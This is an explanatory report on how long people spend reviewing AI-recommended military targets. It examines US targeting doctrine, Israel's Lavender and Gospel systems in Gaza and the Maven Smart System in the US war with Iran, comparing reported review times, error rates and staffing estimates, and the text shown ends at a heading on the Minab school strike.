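# Seconds of human review per AI-recommended target, and what they imply for accountability

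## What is human review of an AI-recommended target, and how is its length measured?

Armed forces use software to propose people, buildings and equipment for attack. Human review is the step at which a person examines a proposal and accepts or rejects it. Israel has reportedly used such software in Gaza since October 2023, and the United States used it in the war with Iran that began in early 2026. Critics have objected to the speed of the process in both wars, partly because an Israeli officer told journalists of spending about 20 seconds on each target.

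A recommended target is a person, building or object that software proposes for attack and that a human must accept or reject. Review time is the active time one person spends examining one recommended target before deciding. It is hard to measure because several people handle a target, sometimes months apart. Many of the figures in circulation describe some other part of the process.

### From nomination to attack

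*Target Development Standards* (2016) and *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), both from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, set out the US procedure step by step, so this section follows that procedure. Both documents predate the Iran war, and commanders can adapt some of the steps. The example used here is an invented one, a warehouse that may hold missiles.

Any military command, service or supporting agency can nominate the warehouse. Analysts open an electronic folder on it and record its location, what it does and why it matters to the enemy. Other staff check the folder independently and send it back with comments if it falls short. Once the folder passes, the warehouse becomes a candidate target.

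The next step is vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind the target is accurate and current. The standard participants are the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (maps and imagery) and the National Security Agency (intercepted signals). They assess nine elements, including identity, location, function and sourcing, and each agency votes to concur, concur with comments, not concur or abstain. An agency abstains when it has no expertise or intelligence of its own on the target. Staff must not record a missing vote as an abstention, and they must tell the commander that it is missing. The agencies normally have ten working days, or at most 48 hours for an expedited request, and a session should cover about 20 candidates to leave time to assess them.

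Commanders can skip these checks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allowed this in their 2016 standards but advised against it. Their 2018 targeting doctrine described vetting as optional and meant for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or possible civilian use, because vetting every target would strain the agencies and take effort away from the hard cases. So US planners were already trading the number of targets against the depth of checking years before the Iran war.

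Vetting checks only whether the warehouse matches its description in the folder, so a separate step, validation, determines whether it is a proper target. Operations staff check whether attacking it would serve the commander's objectives, a legal adviser gives a view on the law of war and the rules of engagement, and a senior officer with delegated authority decides. A valid target goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if conditions apply to attacking it. Hospitals, schools and other protected places belong on a separate no-strike list.

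A target on a list is not yet approved for attack. Units pick targets from the lists and nominate them for a given period. Planners match weapons to the warehouse and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. The commander then approves, amends or rejects a prioritised list, so strike approval often covers many targets at once. Orders go out, the attacking unit plans its mission, and staff confirm during execution that the target is still valid and correctly located. Afterwards, assessors look at the damage.

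All of that is deliberate targeting. For targets that turn up during current operations, usually within the current 24-hour period, US forces use a compressed sequence called dynamic targeting: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The same general standards apply, but staff may know the target in less detail, and a single armed aircraft with good sensors can carry out most of the sequence itself. A review lasting seconds may therefore be most of the review a truck that appeared ten minutes ago ever gets, whereas for the warehouse it is a last confirmation after weeks of vetting.

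RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a London defence institute, describes a broadly similar process for Israeli air strikes, from intelligence processing and analysis through planning and legal advice to the commander's approval and an assessment afterwards. Given the number of strikes early in the war, RUSI thinks it unlikely that a legal officer rigorously examined each one. It suggests that the legal advice may have been reduced to a yes or no on whether the predicted deaths fell within an accepted limit.

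### Where the software comes in

A decision-support system is software that gathers data and recommends or ranks options while a human formally decides. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes three things such a system can do: flag relevant information, forecast events and recommend actions. It can therefore be used at almost any stage of targeting the warehouse. It might propose the building as a target, rank it against others, suggest a munition or help assess the damage.

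The main US military example is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, image-recognition models find possible targets in satellite or drone video and mark them with a yellow box. A user can select a marked object, compare available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same interface. A Pentagon official said this work used to take eight or nine separate systems.

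People disagree about how far the software reaches into Israel's targeting process. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* places it in the early, intelligence-gathering stage, with corroboration and legal review to follow. *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) relays press reports about Lavender, a system that flags suspected militants. According to those reports, analysts review its recommendations and sometimes pass them to a commander, who makes the final decision. The two accounts are compatible on paper, but neither establishes how much the later reviewers re-examine and how much they simply accept from the screen.

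An autonomous weapon, by contrast, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. People make their decisions about it beforehand and in general terms, such as which types of object it may attack. As Blanchard and Bruun point out, a false identification by such a weapon leads straight to an attack unless something stops it, whereas a false recommendation does harm only if a person believes and acts on it. Human review is the safeguard against acting on a false recommendation, so its quality matters a great deal.

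The boundary between decision support and autonomous weapons is less clear than the definitions suggest. The Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides to fire, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reports for the defence publisher Janes that parts of Palantir's platform can run with a human approving the target and the software connecting everything from sensor to weapon. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) argues for judging particular uses separately, and treats intelligence processing and target nomination as distinct kinds of decision support and autonomous weapons as another subject.

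### Four durations

Review time is how long one analyst takes to accept or reject a recommended target, such as a warehouse, after it appears on the screen. The contested reports of checks lasting under a minute in Gaza concern this measure.

The commander's approval time can be far shorter without anyone having been careless. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a commander spends half an hour on a briefing about a list of 300 targets, an average of six seconds each. The commander is weighing priorities and risks, and relies on staff who have already reviewed the target folders. The six-second average becomes alarming if those staff were relying on the commander to do that review.

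Total person-time is the sum of the time everyone spends on a target. Maven's best-known productivity figure concerns person-time. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of an Iraq-war cell with more than 2,000 staff, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. If both cells handled equal numbers of targets over equal periods, person-time per target fell about a hundredfold. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) says the same corps cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. That fits the headcount if "time" means person-time, but a reader could easily take it to mean elapsed time.

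It is hard to tell how much of the lost time was review. Drew Cukor, the founding director of the programme behind Maven, recalled that analysts once spent about 3% of their time analysing data and 97% getting hold of it. Software that fetches data could therefore save a great deal of labour without shortening review. But a hundredfold cut leaves only 1% of the old total, less than the 3% once spent on analysis. These loose figures come from different settings and are weak evidence, but taken literally they imply that people also did less analysis per target.

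The interval between strikes is the easiest duration to calculate but the least informative about review. O'Connor (2026) recounts in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that more than 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or an average of one every 86 seconds or less. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* gives a figure of more than 13,000 in 38 days, or roughly one every four minutes. But a hundred analysts working in parallel could each spend more than two hours on a target while the force struck one every 86 seconds. Staff may also have reviewed many of the targets before the war began.

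Official claims about speed add to the confusion over review time. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI had helped shorten processes from hours or days to seconds. Another commander credited AI with getting threat intelligence to cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. Both statements describe the speed of processing and moving information, which doesn't determine how long an analyst then spends reviewing it.

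### Estimating the average

Where nobody has timed the reviewers, staffing figures give an average person-time per target:

T = R × H × u / N

Here R is the number of reviewers, H is the hours each is on shift, u is the share of the shift they spend reviewing, and N is the number of targets the reviewers decide on during the shift. The rest of the shift goes to briefings, handovers, meals and waiting.

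A hypothetical team of 20 reviewers who work ten-hour shifts and spend 60% of their time reviewing has 20 × 10 × 0.6 = 120 person-hours of review time per shift. Spread over 600 targets, that is 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, per target. If each target must pass four successive checks of equal length, each check gets three minutes. If the number of targets doubles and the team stays the same size, each check gets 90 seconds.

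For comparison, the same formula can be applied to the US vetting guidelines. One agency analyst who did nothing but vetting for ten eight-hour days would have four hours for each of 20 candidates. Two such days, a rough stand-in for the 48-hour deadline, would allow 48 minutes each. Real analysts have other work, so these figures overstate the time one person would have, but several analysts may share the work.

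N should include every recommendation the team decides on, because the rejected ones take time too. If the invented team rejected half of its 600 targets, an outsider who counted only the 300 strikes would calculate 24 minutes per target, twice the true average. Someone who knows the number of strikes but not the staffing can't calculate T.

Even a correct average can mislead, because it hides the shortest reviews. A team that averages three minutes per target over 600 targets spends 30 hours in total, but it could reach that total by spending 27 minutes on each of 60 difficult targets and only 20 seconds on each of the other 540. To see this, an investigator would need the individual times, ideally sorted by type of target and by whether the reviewer accepted or rejected the recommendation. Some short reviews are sensible, because an analyst may see at once that a recommendation is absurd,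 or may already know the target, such as a familiar airfield.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and human control

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kahn and colleagues describe two forms of it, acting on a wrong recommendation and failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decisions, cites earlier research reporting that time pressure, heavy mental load and high stakes make the bias considerably worse.

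Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to dismiss a machine's output even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment. In targeting, it might lead a reviewer to reject a correct warning that a building is a school. The length of a review doesn't show whether the reviewer made one of these errors, which one it was, or whether they made a good decision quickly.

Meaningful human control is the principle that people should have real influence over the use of force, not just a formal role in it. Diplomats and campaigners use the phrase widely but have not agreed on what "meaningful" requires. Article 36, a British campaign group, presented the word as an invitation to work that out. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, raises the concern that time pressure and complexity can make oversight of military AI more formal than meaningful.

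Some researchers doubt that the principle suits fast combat. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) argues that direct human control removes the speed that armies want from these machines, and proposes that people command the mission instead. That would preserve speed but give up much of the target-by-target checking, so it will not satisfy anyone who sees that checking as the main protection for civilians.

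The law of war already requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify their targets, and Andersin concludes that armed forces should ensure enough time to verify those that algorithms generate. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Duration attracts this attention because it is one of the few features of a review that anyone can measure. It doesn't show whether the analyst was alert, understood how the software reached its recommendation or could open the underlying intelligence, which may matter as much.

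## How long did Israeli officers spend on each target in Gaza?

The figure of 20 seconds comes from one officer, who was describing one kind of check on one kind of target early in the war. Another investigation reports review times of three minutes to five hours. The Israeli military disputes the officer's account, but its statements give no review time. A second set of interviews describes the same minimal check, so some officers probably did approve people as targets within seconds. How many people they approved this way, and for how many weeks, is unknown.

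### Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?"

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, first revealed the Lavender system. The system reportedly rates nearly every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant can raise a person's score, and so can changing phones or addresses often. Officers choose a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

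Human Rights Watch (2024) inferred from a lecture and a book by Israeli officers that the software probably used positive-unlabelled learning. In this method, developers give the software records of people they already believe to be militants, plus unlabelled records of everyone else. The software finds traits that these people share and searches for them in the unlabelled records. Developers don't need a list of confirmed civilians, but the software can easily pick out people whose records merely resemble those of militants. Abraham's sources said that it wrongly marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people with the same name as a militant and people using a militant's old phone.

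The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures as targets, including tunnels and the homes of suspected militants. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, quotes former chief of staff Aviv Kochavi as saying that analysts had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza. In the 2021 war, he said, the machine produced 100 a day, which is more than 700 times the old rate.

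"Where's Daddy?" tracks the phones of people already marked and alerts an officer when one of them enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but did not confirm further technical details.

The range of three minutes to five hours covers recommendations from both the Gospel and Lavender, and no source gives a separate figure for the Gospel. A former intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that a person checks the targets before each attack but "need not spend a lot of time on them". Someone from the military's targets division described working through a checklist with no time to look deeply, under managers who cared about the number of targets. Both accounts suggest short reviews, but the 20-second figure applies only to Lavender.

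### Who said "20 seconds"

Six Israeli intelligence officers spoke to Abraham on condition of anonymity. All had served in the war and had worked directly with AI that generates targets. Abraham shared their accounts with the Guardian before publication, so its article *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) is based on the same six interviews. UPI (2024) wrote that the Guardian had confirmed the story, which makes it sound better corroborated than it was.

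The figure comes from an officer whom Abraham calls B., who was drafted right after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and served in a target operations room. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target "at this stage" and handled dozens a day. This stage was a check that the person Lavender had marked was a man. The military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women, so officers treated a woman on the list as a mistake. B. said it doesn't take long to tell a male voice from a female one, which suggests that officers listened to intercepted audio.

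B. said that if the person was a man, there was permission to bomb him, subject to a separate examination of the expected harm to civilians. So B. was timing only the identity check, not that examination, the choice of weapon or the commander's decision.

Abraham cites more than one source for the claim that this was the only human check on alleged junior militants. Only B. gave the 20-second figure. Four of the six officers gave the figure of 37,000 people marked.

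Press coverage has made B. look like several witnesses. The Guardian cites one officer for the 20-second figure and another for a remark about trusting a "statistical mechanism" over a grieving soldier. UPI attributes a complaint about constant pressure for more targets to "another" officer. In Abraham's article, all three statements come from B.

### Which weeks of the war

B. said officers checked Lavender's work more carefully at first and stopped once it seemed to be right most of the time. According to Abraham's sources, the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, which would be around 21 October 2023. Until then, officers had used the system only as an aid.

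The end date is harder to establish, because the officers disagree. One, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions. Another said that the whole Lavender list went into the tracking programs a few weeks into the war, once Israeli brigades had entered Gaza. If E. is right, the army relaxed the checks just as these strikes were ending, so the 20-second check preceded few bombings. The other officer's account would place the practice during some of the heaviest bombing of the war. The sources agreed that by April 2024 the army was no longer mass-producing junior targets to bomb in their homes.

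B.'s account isn't entirely consistent either. He said of the strikes on homes, "We didn't go through them one by one." He may have meant that nobody looked at each man again when the tracking program raised an alert. If he meant that nobody had looked at all, some targets got less than 20 seconds.

### What the check could catch

According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Checking for a male voice would not catch these mistakes, even if the officer listened for ten minutes. An analyst would need recent evidence of who was carrying the phone.

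The army trusted Lavender because intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas 90% of the time. A 10% error rate across 37,000 names means 3,700 people wrongly marked. If the sample was 300 people (the exact size isn't public), sampling error puts the number between roughly 2,400 and 5,000.

The true error rate could well be higher. B. said that on days when targets ran short, officers attacked at a lower threshold, which normally increases the share of wrong names. The definition of a militant was also loose. A source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists said the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he didn't consider militants. If the staff who checked the sample used the same definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly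 identified militants.

The length of Lavender's list is another reason for doubt. The Guardian reported that US and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people. At its peak, the list had at least 7,000 more names than that, although it also covered Islamic Jihad.

### The Washington Post's account

A later Washington Post investigation, *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), gives longer times. It draws on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people. Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, the signals intelligence division behind both systems, had written that people were a "human bottleneck" in producing targets. Under Sariel, the unit cut Arabic specialists and hired engineers until 60% of staff worked in technical roles, twice the share of a decade earlier. That left fewer people who could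 check a recommendation against the original Arabic. An internal audit had found that some of the unit's language software misunderstood slang.

Before the war, analysts had to confirm each entry in the target bank with at least two independent sources. A senior officer and a military lawyer then validated it. After 7 October, about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock. Many of the analysts had to vet recommendations from Lavender and the Gospel, which took between three minutes and five hours. Dwoskin doesn't say who supplied that range or which times apply to which system. The range describes how long vetting could take and doesn't establish three minutes as a required minimum.

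The same article describes much less thorough checks. Analysts had needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to back up a Lavender prediction, but two people said the requirement fell to one at the start of the war. A soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no corroboration at all. Another person said that at times the only requirement was that the target be male. This person accepted halving the work in wartime but objected that the army sometimes cut all of it.

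Dwoskin's witnesses are mostly anonymous too. Some may be the same people who spoke to Abraham, and all of them could have read the earlier article. But they describe a fall from two sources to one and then to none, which Abraham's account lacks, so they were not just repeating it. The two investigations suggest that practice varied by unit and by week, from hours of work on a recommendation to just a check of the person's sex.

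Later approvals may not have made up for a weak first check. According to Dwoskin, an analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but nobody told senior commanders whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. A commander who wanted to check the algorithm's recommendations more closely wouldn't have known which ones they were.

Checks for civilian harm could also be crude. The soldier's unit had to estimate how many people remained in about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts divided the number of phones connecting to a nearby mast by the number of people thought to live in the district. If the result was 25% or less, the software showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The calculation missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had died. The soldier said phoning residents would have been more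 accurate but much slower.

### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF (Israel Defense Forces) told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of operatives eligible for attack. It denied using any AI system that predicts whether someone is a terrorist. It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. On 7 April 2024, its spokesman Nadav Shoshani said that an intelligence officer and a field commander must approve every target, UPI reported.

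The IDF (2024) gave more detail that June in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, last updated in October 2026. It said that a binding procedure requires a trained analyst to identify every target and an authorised officer to approve it, and that a name's appearance in Lavender is never enough. It also said that commanders must weigh the expected harm to civilians for each strike. That contradicts Abraham's sources, who said that the army set a fixed allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The IDF gave no minimum or average review time.

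Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) found that the two sides agree that software makes a first pass through the data but disagree about whether an analyst then does any real work. The IDF describes what its rules require and B. describes what officers did, so both could be telling the truth if officers ignored the rules. But Abraham's sources said that the army itself had approved the shortcut. If so, either an order overrode the procedure for a time or the procedure was different in October 2023.

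The denial about prediction is hard to accept as worded. Human Rights Watch cites a February 2023 presentation in which Unit 8200's head of AI described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. In a lecture that Abraham obtained, the unit's head of AI explained that staff rank the results and choose a threshold, and insisted that people make the final decisions. So the military did have software that scored people as suspected militants, which makes "simply a database" a poor description, though it doesn't prove that officers skipped their checks.

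### Were the reports wrong?

In a footnote to their study of automation bias among West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues judge that the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". They think Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. They cite only Dwoskin's article. Its range of three minutes to five hours supports them, but its passage about checking only that the target was male does not.

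Nobody in either investigation described a time limit on individual decisions, which weakens the claim that officers were allowed only seconds per target. B. took 20 seconds because the check he had to make needed no more, and his testimony is compatible with a system that would have let him spend an hour.

Accepted confidence levels and short reviews aren't rival explanations anyway. The number of wrongly marked people who get through is

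W = N × e × (1 − c)

where N is the number of names reviewed, e is the share that are wrong and c is the catch rate, the share of wrong names that reviewers reject. Take 1,000 names with 10% wrong. If reviewers check only for a male voice and all the wrongly marked people are men, c is zero and all 100 errors get through. A stricter threshold that halved the error rate would cut that to 50 per 1,000 names, and so would a review that caught half the errors. If the officers' account is right, commanders accepted a known error rate and also dropped the checks that could have reduced it.

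One of Abraham's sources defended this trade-off, saying that a junior militant wasn't worth an officer's time and that in war you accept the machine's margin of error. David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because humans had set the wrong rules. He also warned against jumping to conclusions, since the Israeli military had given no independent access to its system.

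RUSI suggests that hurried reviews came from a mix of automation bias, pressure to approve targets and fatigue. Of these, B.'s account best supports pressure as the cause, because he said superiors shouted at officers to bring more targets. Automation bias may have influenced whoever approved the automatic use of the lists, but an officer who skips a check the rules no longer require is following policy.

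### How long would a proper check have taken?

Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each would take 740,000 seconds, or about 206 person-hours. The table compares this with longer reviews. Its third column assumes 100 reviewers who each spend six hours a day on the task. That staffing is invented, but 100 is a third of the 300 soldiers in Dwoskin's account. The last column takes B.'s "dozens" a day to mean 50.

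| Time per name | All 37,000 names | 100 reviewers, six hours a day | One officer, 50 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | about 206 person-hours | about two hours | about 17 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 person-hours | about 3 days | 2.5 hours |
| 10 minutes | about 6,170 person-hours | about 10 days | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 5 hours | 185,000 person-hours | about 308 days | 250 hours |

On these assumptions, B. spent around 17 minutes a day checking voices. At ten minutes a name, checking the same 50 people would have taken a full working day. At that pace, the army could still have checked the entire list in under two weeks, so a shortage of reviewers doesn't by itself explain the 20-second checks. A shortage may explain why nobody spent five hours on each junior suspect. The calculation leaves out the Gospel's recommendations, which the same centre also had to vet, and ten minutes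 may be too short to find a second source on someone the army had never tracked.

Marking a name did not approve a strike. Before attacking a man at home, officers still had to enter him in a tracking program, wait for an alert and examine the expected civilian harm. The list of marked names grew and shrank with the threshold, and 37,000 was its peak length. By the army's count, it attacked 15,000 targets of all kinds in the first 35 days. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) put the total at more than 22,000 by mid-December. Both totals are well below 37,000 and include targets unrelated to Lavender, such as tunnels and rocket launchers. Nobody has published how many people officers approved as targets using the 20-second check, or how many of them the army then bombed.

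### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later reporting has added more about the pressure to produce targets than about review time. In an investigation published in Fortune (2025), the Associated Press used internal documents and interviews to show how faulty data and flawed algorithms can cause the systems to make errors. The Barcelona institute IEMed (2025) noted in its yearbook that the Israeli military had still not let outsiders examine its systems, so nobody could say precisely what they do.

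Ben Daniel argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. According to a summary in Anadolu Agency's *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026), the chief of staff told the cabinet 48 hours into the campaign that the army had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. The chief of staff answered that these were the approved targets, and Netanyahu said he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings flattened. If the exchange happened as described, the demand for more strikes came from the top of government before the army relaxed its checks on Lavender.

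Official inquiries have concentrated on individual incidents. The army's fact-finding mechanism had reviewed about 150 "exceptional operational incidents" by August 2026, according to i24NEWS's *IDF investigates 5 incidents in which civilians were killed during Gaza war* (2026). Owen's *Israel’s military ‘justice’ system is working exactly as intended* (2026) counted two soldiers convicted of harming Palestinians since 7 October. Neither figure measures how long anyone spent on a recommended target. Dwoskin notes that describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel, so named witnesses are unlikely to come forward.

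The army's records could settle most of the dispute. If the software logged its use, the logs would show when an officer opened each target's entry, whether he looked at the underlying intelligence and when he decided. The written approval from around 21 October 2023 and the targeting procedure then in force would show whether officers who checked only that the target was a man were following an order, using a permitted exception or breaking the rules. The report on the accuracy test would give the sample size, the threshold and the definition of a Hamas member. The target files for the men the army bombed at home should list the corroborating sources and the people who approved each step.

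The rejection rate would be especially useful, because it doesn't depend on anyone having timed the reviews. If officers rejected women and almost nobody else, they were making the check that B. described, even if each review took three minutes.

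## How much review did US targeting with Maven allow before and during the Iran war?

Nobody has published how long US staff spent reviewing each target in the Iran war. The closest figure is from 2024, when Bloomberg reported that one officer could sign off 80 targets an hour with the Maven Smart System, which leaves at most 45 seconds for each. The deadliest known targeting error of the war, a US missile strike on a primary school in Minab, began with a database entry that was about ten years out of date. Whether a slower review would have caught the error depends on what the reviewers could see besides that entry.

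### What Maven does for a targeting team

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the version of Maven that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed through a series of exercises. The software highlights possible targets. Once analysts have picked one, it sends the strike request up the chain of command for approval and then to a firing unit. Without Maven, the Army staff who coordinate such strikes had no easy access to satellite images and did most of this work by hand.

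By 2026 Maven was taking in more than 179 data feeds, according to Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author cited by GZERO Media (2026). The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that during planning for the Iran war Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it, according to Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* adds that Maven identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed a line of attack.

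Fetching data faster need not shorten anyone's review. A summary is riskier, because a busy reviewer may read it in place of the file.

### The pre-war figures in seconds

The comparison between the corps' 20-person targeting cell and the Iraq-war cell of 2,000 also appears in Probasco's study. Her team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. The study omits details of how the Army uses Maven because the system is still in operation, so readers can't tell whether the small cell checked each target as closely as the large one had. The corps was also working with practice targets, so a wrong choice would not have killed anyone.

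The same study reports that Army leaders hoped firing units could make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, counting the targets they dismiss as well as those they choose. One person making all of these decisions would have 3.6 seconds for each. If 20 people divided them up, worked separately and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each. Probasco presents this as a vision for the future, so it is weak evidence about how anyone worked in 2024, let alone during the Iran war.

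Bloomberg's figure comes closer to one person's review time. The officer's rate rose from 30 targets an hour without Maven to 80 with it, which cut the maximum average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. Any pauses during the hour would have left less time for review. Sign-offs were therefore already short before Maven. The officer may have spent the other 75 seconds studying the target or waiting for an image to load, and Maven reduced scrutiny only if that time went to studying.

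Manson describes an artillery targeter whose scrutiny apparently suffered. He was sceptical of Maven at first but came round to it, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets came up, GZERO Media reports. He could see little of why the software had flagged them. Manson works for Bloomberg, so the targeter may be the same officer who signed off 80 targets an hour, and the two accounts can't safely be counted as separate evidence.

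Accepting everything Maven identified would have been a bad policy at the time. Tech Brew cites US military tests in which, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with about 84% for human analysts. The tests measured object recognition, such as telling a truck from a tree, and not the error rate among targets that reached an officer for sign-off. That rate would be lower if analysts had already removed the false identifications.

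Manson also writes that the whole Maven system could process around 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added language models, and 5,000 a day afterwards. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet that summarises an excerpt from Manson's book, attributes these numbers to officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency but describes them as targets hit. US forces had hit only 5,500 targets in Iran by 11 March, 12 days into the war, or about 460 a day. If 5,000 is the number that Maven can process, spending ten minutes reviewing each target at full capacity would take about 830 person-hours a day, or roughly 140 people each reviewing for six hours.

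### Combat use before 2026

US forces had been using Maven in combat for eight years when the Iran war began, but had said little about it. According to Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, the first public statement linking Maven to particular strikes came in February 2024, after the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published a study of Maven's early use in Somalia. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that civilian harm increased after the US military introduced the software there. The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), adds that there is no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The study relies on Manson's reporting to date Maven's arrival to December 2017, when US special forces at Baledogle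 airbase received it. Developers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia.

The number of US strikes that Maven aided is still classified, so Shabibi could relate harm to the period when Maven was present but couldn't compare strikes that used it with strikes that didn't. Other changes could explain the rise. Earlier in 2017, for example, the Trump administration had loosened the rules for air strikes in parts of Somalia, which might have increased civilian deaths even without new software. The study is stronger evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes much safer than for the claim that Maven caused deaths. It also can't show how long anyone looked at what the software detected.

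Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria in 2019, when US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. Even if he was telling the truth, the software had correctly found a vehicle. Someone needed to check who was in it, and a commander in the middle of a raid presumably had little time for that.

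### One strike every 86 seconds

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, an average of one every 86 seconds or less. Strikes ran in parallel, so this interval doesn't measure review time, and there is good evidence that staff had done much of the preparation before the war. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post the United States had spent decades developing plans and targets for a war with Iran. Planners added hundreds more locations in the weeks before the attack. The Israeli military said the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" finding sites and building lists. If that means 5,000 hours, and the lists held only the 8,900 or so targets the two militaries had hit by 11 March, the average is about 34 minutes per target. The true average could be much higher or lower, and it includes time spent finding targets as well as checking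 them.

Reviewers would have looked over the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to the former military officials who spoke to Albergotti. The number of reviewers isn't public. If ten of them had each worked 20 hours over those two days, they could have spent 12 minutes on each of 1,000 targets. Two reviewers working the same hours could have spent just under two and a half minutes on each.

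The pace slowed after the first day, averaging about 340 targets a day over 38 days by the Washington Institute's count. O'Connor has the total reaching 13,000 by the one-month mark, which would be about 430 a day. Despite the slower pace, the later targets did not necessarily get a longer review, because staff could prepare the opening strikes before the war but must have found some of the later targets during the fighting.

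| Figure | Time per target | What the time describes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 targets an hour, one officer without Maven | 2 minutes | One person's sign-off, at most |
| 80 targets an hour, one officer with Maven | 45 seconds | One person's sign-off, at most |
| 1,000 decisions an hour, Army goal | 3.6 seconds, or 72 seconds if 20 people decide separately | A hoped-for pace |
| 5,000 targets a day, Maven's capacity | about 17 seconds | Processing by the whole system |
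| Over 1,000 targets in 24 hours, Iran war | 86 seconds or less | Interval between strikes |
| About 13,000 targets in 38 days, Iran war | about 4 minutes | Interval between strikes |

Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators' windows for reviewing intelligence were "exceedingly small", but gave no figure. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article summarising a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, reports that staff used to take hours to build and vet lists of proposed targets, and that Maven helped cut this to minutes. These times are for whole lists, so the time per target depends on how long the list was. Forty minutes would average two minutes per target on a list of 20, but six seconds on a list of 400.

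### The school in Minab

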